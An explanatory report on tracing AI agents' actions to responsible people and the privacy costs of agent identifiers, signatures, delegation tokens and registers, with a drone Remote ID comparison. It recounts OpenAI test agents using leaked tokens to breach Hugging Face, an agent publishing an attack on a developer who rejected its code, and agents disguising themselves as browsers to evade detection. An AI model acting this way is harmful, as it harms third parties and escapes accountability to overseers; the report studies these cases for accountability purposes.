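# Traceability and privacy in identifying which AI agent acted

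## What it takes to connect an agent's action to a person

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions with little step-by-step direction, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. When an action causes harm or creates an obligation, someone may need to know which agent acted and who is responsible for it. Attribution means connecting an observed action to the agent that took it, and that agent to a responsible person or organisation.

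Several tools can help connect an agent's action to a person. An agent can show an identifier to the parties it deals with, a register can list agents and their owners, and companies can keep logs of what agents did. These tools also record what people do through their agents, such as the trips they plan, the hours they work, and the letters they want help with. Records detailed enough to identify a wrongdoer are usually detailed enough to track an ordinary customer. The privacy risk depends on who holds each record and who else can read it.

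### The parties, when an agent books a trip

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York". The traveller is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. A travel company deploys the agent and holds the account it runs on, so the company is the operator. A traveller who installed agent software at home would be both user and operator.

The travel company probably does not run the AI model itself. Its software sends text to a vendor, the company that hosts the model, and the text it gets back determines the agent's next step. The hotel, the booking site and the card company are services, which here means any website, company, person or other agent that the agent deals with. The state (a police force, a regulator, a court) usually gets involved only when something goes wrong.

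In this case the agent books a suite at three times the price the traveller had in mind. The hotel wants payment, and the traveller refuses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine uses the same request and a similar mishap in its commentary on the AI AGENT Act, a bill on consumer agents that reached the US Senate in July 2026. The firm notes that the bill has no rule for dividing such a loss among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers, or for deciding when an agent can legally bind its user. Attribution cannot settle those questions either, but it can establish which agent made the booking, on whose account and for whom. A court would need those facts under any rule.

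### Three links, and who holds the evidence

Attributing an agent's action to a person requires linking the action to an agent instance, the instance to an account, and the account to a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that the law can hold responsible. Usually no single party has the evidence for all three links.

An instance is one running copy of an agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe it as the model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. Thousands of travellers may use the same booking software on the same day, but only one copy reserved the suite. The hotel has the reservation, its time and perhaps the network address it came from. The travel company's logs, if it keeps any, show which copy sent that request. Matching the hotel's record to those logs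 connects the action to the instance. This gets harder as operators grow. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that a single operator runs many agents at once, and that one task can start several agents and sessions.

The vendor's records matter most for linking an instance to an account. Chocron and colleagues assume that a vendor logs the input, output, time, session and account of every call to its model, and keeps the log for a limited period. The vendor sees only those calls, so its log may contain an instruction to reserve the suite without showing whether the operator's software carried it out. The hotel saw the reservation, but the reservation need not identify the vendor, the session or the account. The account belongs to the travel company, so identifying the traveller also requires that company's customer records. If the operator runs the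 model on its own computers, there are no vendor records.

An account is only a database entry, and AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note, so a claim has to be made against a human or a corporation. They use the term identity binding for authenticating someone's identity and then linking it to an agent instance or its actions. The recorded link is the binding. Banks already authenticate their customers because the law requires it, but many other services know only a pseudonym. More than one legal person may need to be identified, such as the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them both.

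An agent can be bound to a person without publishing the person's name. Chan and colleagues compare this to car licence plates and the registries that link them to owners. Only authorised parties could have access to the name, or the binding could reveal a single fact, such as that a real person is responsible for the agent.

Chocron and colleagues concede that agents are no more anonymous than people, since they act through the same accounts and networks, and that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, financial trails and legal process. They worry about volume, and point to the public catalogue of software flaws, where submissions grew 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, but its backlog still grew. This is an analogy, and a count of unsolved agent incidents would be better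 evidence. Two incidents from 2026 do show where the link between an agent's action and a person breaks in practice.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers host and share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure over a weekend. The company had plenty of evidence of what the system did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff used AI tools to reconstruct the timeline from this log and work out which login secrets the intruder had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days.

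Hugging Face still could not tell who was responsible for the intrusion, and reported it to the police. It also did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but both guesses were wrong.

On July 19 an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving login details in its internal systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), investigators found what the company's own agents had been doing during an internal test of hacking ability, and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20. The company notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement publicly on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise its test was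 connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about login details found in its own inquiry. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already begun containing and reconstructing the attack by then. Five days had passed since Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

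The number of agents involved became clear only from OpenAI's records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to work at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, using transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face had seen thousands of actions on its own servers from a swarm of short-lived machines, which is hard to separate into individual instances from the outside.

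The accounts were misleading too. OpenAI's report describes an agent collecting 14 working access tokens for Hugging Face that other people had left exposed on the internet. An agent later used them in the attack, so tracing the tokens to their owners would have led to people who had nothing to do with it. An account name in a service's log is stronger evidence of whose credentials were used than of who used them.

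Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings, connecting the agents' actions to a person took almost no further work. OpenAI was both vendor and operator, there was no outside user, and a company is already a legal person. If the agents had belonged to a customer, someone would still have had to link a billing account to a name. The match also depended partly on luck, since the alert that prompted OpenAI's inquiry concerned its own systems, and partly on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. Chocron and colleagues observe that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor and ask it to intervene, and they build a tracing protocol to fill that gap.

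### The matplotlib agent, February 2026

Five months earlier, an agent had acted under a public account whose owner nobody could identify. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. Willison (2026) recounted on February 12 that an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had proposed a small change to the library. Shambaugh recognised the change as AI-generated and closed the proposal. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had published attacking him for doing so.

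Connecting the post to the agent was easy because the account and the blog were public. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own series, reconstructs the agent's activity from GitHub's public data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the 1,100-word attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the software was acting on its own. The activity did not indicate who had started the software, and Shambaugh could not see any information GitHub had about the account's owner.

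Shambaugh then invited the operator to make contact, anonymously if they preferred, and proposed a test. Anyone claiming to be the operator would send Shambaugh a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing their name.

*The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, published by The Decoder, reported that the operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. In an account that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment. The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also said they switched between models from several vendors so that no one company could see everything the agent did. If that is true, a cooperative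 vendor could have supplied only part of the agent's activity, though one vendor's billing record might have been enough to name the operator.

All of this rests on the word of someone nobody can question. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. Without the operator's logs, there is little evidence to refine these estimates. Not knowing the operator's name therefore also made it hard to tell whether the agent had acted alone or on instructions.

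Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account was inactive by the time the follow-up post appeared. To make that request, Shambaugh needed a way to reach the operator but not the operator's name, which a lawsuit would have required. Shambaugh had also found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but withheld them to avoid setting off a witch hunt.

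### What the records expose, and to whom

Shambaugh's restraint protected a name, which is the most obvious thing an agent's records can reveal. The hotel in New York needs the guest's name, but a site the agent visits only to compare prices does not.

Records can also expose the pattern of someone's activity, even when no name is attached. Monthly bookings near the same cancer hospital are revealing even if the hotel group doesn't know who the guest is, and an outsider may later be able to work out the name from the dates. Linkability is the ability to tell that two separate actions were done for the same person. Shambaugh worked out the agent's whole working rhythm from GitHub data, without any company's help. Such patterns can also mislead. Shambaugh's chart of the agent's activity by time of day seemed mostly to reflect when American programmers were awake, because the agent spent much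 of its time replying to them.

The content an agent handles can also expose people who never chose to use one. To find travel dates, a booking agent may read the user's inbox, and whatever it reads can go to the model's vendor, including a colleague's complaint or a companion's passport number. Investigators face the same problem when they send logs to a vendor's model. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its attack log with commercial vendors' models, but their safety filters blocked the material. Its staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own machines, and noted that this also kept the attacker data and the login secrets in the log inside the company.

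Whether this matters to the traveller depends on who is looking, because the four possible observers of the New York booking see quite different information.

| Observer | Name | Pattern of activity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services, such as the hotel | Needed for the guest | Its own bookings, and more if it can match records with other services | The request and anything the agent sends with it |
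| The vendor | The operator's account, and the traveller's name if it appears in the text | Time and session of every model call | Input and output of every model call |
| The public | Nothing, unless the agent acts in the open under a name | Whatever the agent does in the open | Whatever the agent publishes |
| The state | Whatever it can lawfully demand from those who hold it | Records from several companies, joined together | Stored logs, if they still exist |

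Protecting a user's privacy from one observer often means exposing more to another. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names so that agents need not display them. The hotel and the public would then learn less, but the intermediary would learn more, and the state would have one convenient place to request the names. Relying on vendor logs involves a similar tradeoff, since the agent need not show the hotel any identifier, but only if the vendor keeps account-linked records of what the user asked for and what the agent read.

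A traveller who distrusts vendors can run the model at home. The vendor then no longer sees the agent's activity, but there is also no vendor log for an investigator to use after a theft. The hotel still sees what it saw before. The operator of MJ Rathbun split the agent's work among vendors so that each saw only part of it, but anyone could still download everything the agent did on GitHub.

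## Identifiers that an agent shows to others, and what they reveal

The hotel in New York could trace its reservation more easily if the agent had shown an identifier when it booked, because the hotel could quote that identifier to the travel company along with the time and network address. This works only if impostors cannot copy the identifier and somebody can look up the account behind it. But if an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the businesses it deals with can also tell that they are serving the same customer. How well an identifier works for tracing a booking or recognising a customer depends on what it refers to, how long it lasts and who sees it.

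### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an ID to each instance of an AI system. It compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of one particular Boeing 747, not just facts about the type.

Their ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. It can be random, or it can encode a fact such as when the instance started. The attributes are anything else that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance, such as past incidents, safety test results, the operator's standing instructions to the model, or a list of other instances it has started. An ID can hold these directly or link to them, for example in a database of incidents.

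In the 2024 proposal, an instance is roughly one chat session, and asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. The definition Chan and colleagues adopted in 2025 also includes the agent's memory, so an agent that remembers a traveller from trip to trip could keep one ID for years.

The attributes create a separate privacy problem. An operator's instructions to the model may contain the user's personal details alongside text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, which the other party would want to know about. The 2024 proposal therefore allows an operator to show different attributes to different parties, and suggests that the user's identity may be suitable only for government authorities. It also acknowledges that a party that obtains the identity can pass it on. Auditors, regulators and people who exploit a data breach may also get an ID from someone else's records.

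In 2025, researchers separated three functions that are easily combined in one ID. Identity binding links an agent instance to a legal person. Certification makes, checks and withdraws claims about the instance, such as which tools it can use, what data it collects and how much autonomy it has. The agent ID is a container that identifies the instance and can point to its certificates. Separating these functions lets a service ask for less information. A hotel worried about overspending may want only a certificate that the agent has a spending limit, without a name, while a court needs the identity binding. Even without a binding, the hotel can use the ID to recognize a returning agent.

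### How a service checks a signed request

Programs that visit websites normally send a user-agent string, a line of text naming the browser or program. Any program can send any string, so the string doesn't prove which program sent it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues described three ways to abuse an ID: someone could alter it on its way to the service, invent one and credit it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The encryption that secure websites already use prevents the alteration. Signing each request makes it much harder to invent or misuse an ID.

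A digital signature relies on two matching keys, which are long numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. For the hotel booking, the procedure would go like this:

1. The travel company creates the two keys and posts the public key on its own website.
2. The agent prepares its request to the hotel. Its software selects the parts to sign, such as the hotel's web address and the type of request, and adds the time, an expiry time, a label for the key and a random number that it will use only once.
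3. The software combines the selected text, m, with the private key to compute a signature, s, and sends s along with the request.
4. The hotel's server uses the label to fetch the public key and runs a check on m, s and that key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced s from exactly that text.
5. The server rejects the request if it has expired or if the random number has appeared before. Without this step, anyone who got hold of a copy could send it again.

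RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, sets the format for signing web requests. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes such standards, have been adapting it to bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT Agent's requests in the RFC 9421 format. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found no other that signed requests this way at the end of 2025.

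A valid signature is evidence that someone with the private key sent the request, but not that the traveller wanted the room. It protects only the parts that the software signed, so the dates and room type in a booking form are open to dispute unless the software also signed a code computed from the form's contents. If the travel company later replaces its keys, the hotel will need a saved copy of the old public key to use the signature as proof.

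An attacker can leave the signature out. If services refused every unsigned request, they would shut out many harmless agents and perhaps some people. The 2024 proposal instead recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact real people. It suggested that services could slow down agents without IDs but should still admit them.

### Whose authority the agent carries

An airline that checks the signature on a request learns whose software sent it, but not whether that software may spend the passenger's money. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes this point about identity systems in general, and adds that an agent can prove it is authorized to do something without naming the person who authorized it.

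A delegation token is one way to do this. It is a credential, a digitally signed statement that others can check without asking the issuer. A typical token lists the issuer, the person or a pseudonym for them, the agent's public key, the service that may accept the token, the permitted actions and an expiry time. For example, a traveller's token might allow the holder of a certain key to buy one economy ticket from one airline for up to $400 before Friday evening. The airline checks the issuer's signature on the token and then checks that the request was signed with the key listed in the token. If it skips the second check, anyone who copies the token can use it. This is how the access tokens that an OpenAI agent collected before the Hugging Face attack worked for someone other than their owners.

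*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system for agents that includes a delegation layer. This layer ties an agent's actions to a human for a limited time, partly so that the human cannot later disown them. The paper's list of violations includes using a permission nobody gave the agent, exceeding its budget and acting after its time is up. If the agent in New York had carried a token with a price limit, the hotel could have seen that a suite at three times the intended price was outside the agent's authority. The token would then have been useful evidence about who should bear the loss.

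A service can enforce a limit on an agent only if it can read the limit. An airline that reads "up to $400" has little reason to offer the seat for $250. The traveller could instead set the limit with the card company, which would decline a larger charge without telling the airline why.

Flanagan argues more broadly that dealings between agents can reveal a person's purpose and constraints as well as their actions. Someone who browses several airline sites leaves a record of those visits. Flanagan contrasts this with instructing an agent to find a flight that suits a particular medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. None of the parties needs all of these details, but engineers are working on ways to pass a user's intent and authority along a chain of agents, and someone may be able to put the details back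 together. Flanagan offers no measurements, but the risk follows fairly directly from how delegation works, because an agent can't pass an instruction to another company's agent without disclosing it.

### Software, instance or sub-agent

A key identifies whatever uses it, which may be less specific than an investigator would like. OpenAI's signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, which has many users. If all copies of the agent sign with the same key, a hotel must ask OpenAI which one made a booking, and until OpenAI answers, the traveller is hidden among the other users. A traveller who runs an agent at home with its own private key is not hidden in this way, because every signature from that key points to the same household, even if nobody knows whose it is.

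Flanagan reports that engineers at an IETF meeting in San Francisco discussed this confusion in OAuth, the standard by which people let one online service act on their account at another. Flanagan complains that designers have often been vague about whether OAuth's identifier for the software making a request refers to a program or to one running copy of it.

Sub-agents make identification harder. A travel agent program may start one helper to look for flights and another to look for hotels. If the helpers share one key, as they do in a Chinese identity system, an airline cannot tell them apart. If each has its own key and nothing links the two, the airline and the hotel cannot tell that the helpers are connected. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that each new instance's ID could link to the ID of the instance that created it. They had in mind an influence campaign in which one instance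 creates many others, each assigned to a different target. The links would let an investigator trace all the instances to one campaign and one user. They would also let the airline and the hotel see that the two helpers were planning a single trip.

Software can also copy itself, or people can copy it, and the private key can be copied with it. Ramil and colleagues observe that nothing inherent distinguishes one agent from thousands built the same way. Besides the key, their system also checks fingerprints of the AI model's design and of the agent's behaviour over time. They prove, under stated assumptions, that the combination exposes an operator who secretly swaps in a different model. An exact copy that includes the private key would presumably pass, since its model and behaviour are the same. The checks might also burden honest operators who change models often. The operator of MJ Rathbun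 reported switching between several vendors' models, and each switch would have needed a new fingerprint.

### How finely to record

Designers must also choose how often an agent gets a new identifier and how much of its activity each record covers. Suppose a traveller and an agent spend an afternoon planning a trip to New York, and the hotel booking goes wrong.

| What gets an identifier | What an investigator can establish | What an observer with the records can learn |
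|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only what the hotel and the network happened to log | Each service knows its own dealings |
| The session | That this afternoon's session made the booking | Which sites the session used, if they compare records |
| Each call to a service or model | Which request reserved the suite, and which model call came before it | The order and timing of every step |
| Each message | Whether the traveller asked for a suite or the agent picked it | The course of the conversation, and its content if the record keeps the text |

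*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes a design near the bottom of this table. It is one person's draft for a communication protocol between agents, not a standard, and had an expiry date of December 3, 2026. The design gives separate identifiers to the agent, its owner, the session, the task, the request, the response and the action, and to the check and the decision that authorised the action. The agent's identifier is a 64-character code computed from a signed founding document, and it stays the same for as long as the agent operates. The owner's identifier leads to a record of a legal identity, and may be a national identity number where the law allows.

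The draft also chains the records together. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, which is a short code that changes if any part of that record changes. Each hash therefore depends on all the earlier records. If an operator later edits record 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 2. The draft treats a break in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission. The chain doesn't reveal records that were false when the operator wrote them.

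Finer records help an investigator because they narrow a complaint about an afternoon to one request or one instruction. On their own, they do not necessarily help anyone track the user. If an agent sends a fresh random number with every request, two companies that compare their numbers will find nothing in common. Tracking the user requires a record that links the numbers, which an investigator needs too, so privacy depends on who holds that record. If the travel company keeps it, the hotel must ask for it, and the company can refuse or demand a court order. Under Hood's draft, the agent sends its permanent identifier and its owner's with every request, so every service it deals with can link the requests from the start.

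A person could use separate agents for medical matters and job hunting, but if that person is the registered owner of both, the clinic and the job board would receive the same owner identifier, so their records could be linked. Hood also intends a regulator, an auditor or a company on the other side of a deal to be able to reconstruct the whole chain. This is a strong guarantee for a firm in a commercial dispute, but it could also let a landlord with access to the neighbouring records follow a tenant's agent into its other dealings.

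### Four services and six pairs

Suppose someone's agent books a clinic appointment, posts a CV on a job board under an alias, buys a plane ticket and applies to rent a flat. If it shows all four services the same global ID, any two of them can compare records and find that they have a customer in common. Since n services make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, four services make six pairs and ten make 45.

The global ID doesn't have to contain a name to reveal one. The airline has the passenger's legal name, so the job board can identify the person behind the alias with a single match to the airline's record. The landlord could learn that the applicant is looking for work, and a recruiter could learn about the clinic.

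A pairwise pseudonym prevents this match because it stays the same for one service and is different for every other. The agent's software can make one by keeping a secret, k, and using it to compute a keyed hash of the service's web address. The clinic might see 7f3a at every visit while the job board always sees c91e. These pseudonyms look random, and nobody without k can predict them. Web addresses are public, so if the software used only the agent's global ID and the address, anyone who knew the global ID could compute all four pseudonyms. The agent also needs a different signing key for each service, because a shared public key would link the records again. Some web login systems already give each site a different number for the same user.

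If the agent submits a forged reference, the landlord can still report its pseudonym. Whoever holds k can work out which agent that was, and the binding links that agent to a person. Attribution then takes an extra step and depends on the holder of k cooperating. If the operator holds k, the user has gained privacy from the four services but not from the operator. But an agent that cheats the landlord can approach the airline with a clean record, unless the airline learns of the misconduct some other way, such as through a register or a credential without a name.

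Ordinary details can make the agent's records linkable again. If the agent pays the clinic, the airline and the landlord's application fee with one card, those three can link their records by keeping the card number or by sharing a payment processor that can match it. The clinic and the landlord probably have the same home address as well. The job board has no card or address, so its three pairs remain unlinked. But suppose a recruiter there confirms at 10:02 an interview in Denver, and at 10:04 the agent buys a ticket to Denver for the morning of the interview. The timing alone would be weak evidence, but few passengers will fit the time, the city and the date. Once the job board and the airline match their records, the card connects the job board to the clinic and the landlord too, making all six pairs linkable.

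The user can make this harder with a different virtual card number for each business, a forwarding email address and random delays between errands. The bank that issues the virtual numbers still sees every payment, and a landlord will still want to know the applicant's name.

### What a trail of visited sites reveals

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an agent's browsing reveals about its user's request. The agents in the study research a question by visiting many websites, typically between 70 and 140 different sites per request. The observer was a party on the network, such as an internet provider or an employer's firewall, rather than a group of websites sharing an ID. It could see the names of the sites, the order, the timing and the amount of data, but no page contents.

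To carry out the attack, the observer first runs a research agent on practice questions and records the trail that each one produces. The observer then gives a language model a few of these question-trail pairs and asks it to reconstruct the question behind a new trail. The researchers had GPT-4 rate how closely each reconstruction matched the original question. For the agent that leaked most, the average scores on 20 test questions, out of 1, were 0.77 for having the same goal, 0.735 for using the same type of source, and 0.52 for getting the subject right.

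These figures are the basis for the paper's main claim that the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in a user's request. The 73% is an average similarity score that a model assigned, not the share of requests recovered. For two other agents, which left less of a trail, the same score was between 0.54 and 0.57. Still, an internet provider that can tell a customer is comparing treatments for depression has learned something private, even if it gets the wording wrong.

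The researchers then gave the observer several sessions from the same user. The users were fictional people from an existing dataset that lists 32 traits for each, such as age, religion and political ideology. GPT-4o wrote a week of requests for each person, and an agent carried them out. The attack recovered up to 19 of the 32 traits. This result is the most relevant to identifiers because the attack depends on knowing that the sessions belong to one user. The observer could link them through something like a home network address. Services could link them through a shared ID and would also see the content of their own pages, but only on participating sites. Jeong and colleagues did not test that case, and their fictional users' traits may be easier to infer than those of real users.

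The attack still worked when the researchers hid 40% of the trail. Decoy requests and restrictions on which sites the agent visited made the attack 29% less effective on average, with almost no loss in the quality of the agent's work. The experiment assumes that the user has neither a VPN (a service that hides browsing from the local network) nor encrypted lookup of site names. The finding matters most to the traveller who runs a model at home to avoid vendors, because the agent's traffic then leaves from the traveller's own connection.

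Visits to just four sites, such as the clinic, job board, airline and landlord, may be enough to single someone out. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier research by Oliveira and others in which as few as four visited domains were enough to re-identify most users in real datasets.

### How many agents announce themselves

At the end of 2025, most prominent AI agents gave no public sign of showing an identifier. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI. Seven published a stable user-agent string and a range of network addresses, which together let a website check a visitor's claim to be that agent. Six explicitly used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser, along with home or local network addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. The product Browser Use advertised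 that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

The researchers read public documents and wrote to the companies but did not test what the agents sent, so an agent with no documented practice may still identify itself. Developers of business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers, so practice may vary by customer. The count is almost a year old. Publishing a string does not guarantee that a company always uses it. Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes strings for its web crawlers, but the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic strings to avoid blocks.

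A website can try to recognise agents that don't announce themselves, so users can't rely on an unannounced agent to keep them unnoticed. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents a method for fingerprinting web agents at several layers, using an instrumented test site and logs of their activity there. Fingerprinting provides a guess rather than the proof a signature would give, and it can also misidentify people.

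Flanagan lists several reasons why a service might want to identify an agent, and they call for different information. For liability, the service needs a way to reach a responsible person. For security, it may need proof that the agent has permission. To serve agents a faster, plainer version of a page, it only needs to know that the visitor is an agent. Some companies also have a commercial reason, because an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing advertisements threatens their income. A website can use a label that identifies agents to serve them better or to turn them away, and the second possibility is at the centre of the main court case about agents that don't identify themselves.

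### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for a user, working with the user's permission inside their password-protected Amazon account. According to the law firm Cooley's account of the case, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, and restrict them to the public parts of the site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

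In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and demanded that Perplexity's Comet agents identify themselves and stop appearing as Google Chrome. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

Amazon could tell which customer was responsible without an identifier, because the assistant was logged in to that customer's account, but Amazon could not readily tell whether a person or a program was clicking. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent must disclose that it is an agent. Requiring this would do little for attribution in a store where every buyer has an account, but would help more on sites without accounts.

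On March 9, 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to stop, on the ground that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had allowed. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, note that stays kept the order from taking effect. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers with help from Perplexity's tool, so Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity did. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. The digital rights group EFF, which also filed a brief, called the court's reasoning a "commonsense technical interpretation".

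The ruling was narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court was ruling on a preliminary order and an early record, and did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation. The court also did not need to decide whether an agent must announce itself, because it had already found a reason to reject the hacking claim. ZwillGen expects an agent's technical design to matter in later cases. Ropes & Gray describe Comet's assistant as depending on both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. A court might rule differently if an agent shopped for weeks without the user's involvement.

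Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the lawsuit continued in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes an amended complaint, filed on September 21, that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

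A second dispute was reported the same day. Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods. The block suggests that a store can recognise an agent that does not identify itself.

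Amazon argues that an application that buys from other businesses for a customer should operate openly and respect each business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant". Someone shopping for a friend doesn't usually have to tell the store, though a person can't visit stores nearly as fast as an agent can. Amazon also told reporters that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, which is close to the commercial motive that Flanagan describes. A user may have good reasons not to announce an agent to a store with that motive. Flanagan mentions people who need an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and labelling their agents might also reveal the disability.

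If Amazon's contract claims succeed, the duty to identify an agent would come from each website's terms for its customers. One store could require agents to identify themselves and then ban them, while another could choose not to require identification.

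## Drone Remote ID: a public identifier with a closed register

A government could set one identification rule for everyone instead of leaving each website to write its own. The United States has done this for drones with a system called Remote ID. A drone broadcasts an identifying number by radio while it flies. Anyone nearby can read the number, but only officials can look up the owner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, compares the number to a licence plate. Chan and colleagues use the same comparison in their proposal for linking agents to people.

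### What a drone broadcasts

The Remote ID rule, Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams) and lighter ones flown for anything other than recreation. *Operating Requirement*, in the government's online eCFR, requires a drone to broadcast its Remote ID from takeoff to shutdown. If the broadcast stops in mid-air, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

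Pilots can comply in three ways. They can fly a "standard" drone with Remote ID built in, or attach a broadcast module to an older drone and keep it in sight. A drone with neither must stay in its pilot's sight and within an area the FAA has recognised for the purpose, usually at the request of a flying club or school. *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a federal appeals court decision on the rule, sets out what the first two kinds of drone must send.

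| Content of the message | Standard drone | Drone with an add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The drone's serial number, or a session ID | The module's serial number |
| Drone's position | Latitude, longitude and altitude | The same |
| Pilot's position | Latitude, longitude and altitude of the control station | The takeoff point |
| Velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency status, such as a low battery | Yes | Not required |

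The message goes out in plain text over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi at least once a second, so a phone with a suitable app can read it. The drone owner who challenged the rule in court put the range at about one mile, while Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* gives two to three miles.

If a drone hovers over someone's garden, the homeowner can open an app and see its serial number, height and speed, and where the pilot is standing, but not the pilot's name. The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2021) acknowledges that people with receivers could find the operator this way, which several commenters had objected to. A pilot standing in their own driveway reveals their home address, which is often enough to find their name without any register.

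### From the serial number to a name

The manufacturer gives each drone or module a unique serial number. The owner supplies that number to the FAA when registering, along with a name and contact details. When an official asks about the number, the FAA looks for the matching registration.

The match identifies the owner, who may not have been flying. The FAA says it cannot confirm who the operator was without a further step, such as contacting the owner. Investigators of an AI agent have the same difficulty when an account leads them to a company but not to the employee who used the agent.

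The FAA may have no access to another country's registration records, which would prevent it from looking up a drone registered there. The operator of such a drone must therefore send the FAA a name, address, phone number and serial number before flying in the United States.

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs how federal agencies handle records that they retrieve by name or another personal identifier. Each agency must publish a notice describing these records and the "routine uses" for which it discloses them to outsiders. The Department of Transportation's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2023), the notice for aircraft registrations, covers names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. The department keeps the registrations permanently. How closed the register is depends largely on the routine uses, which the department can add to by publishing a new notice. The act does not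 stop a private person from recording the broadcasts.

### Session IDs, promised but not available

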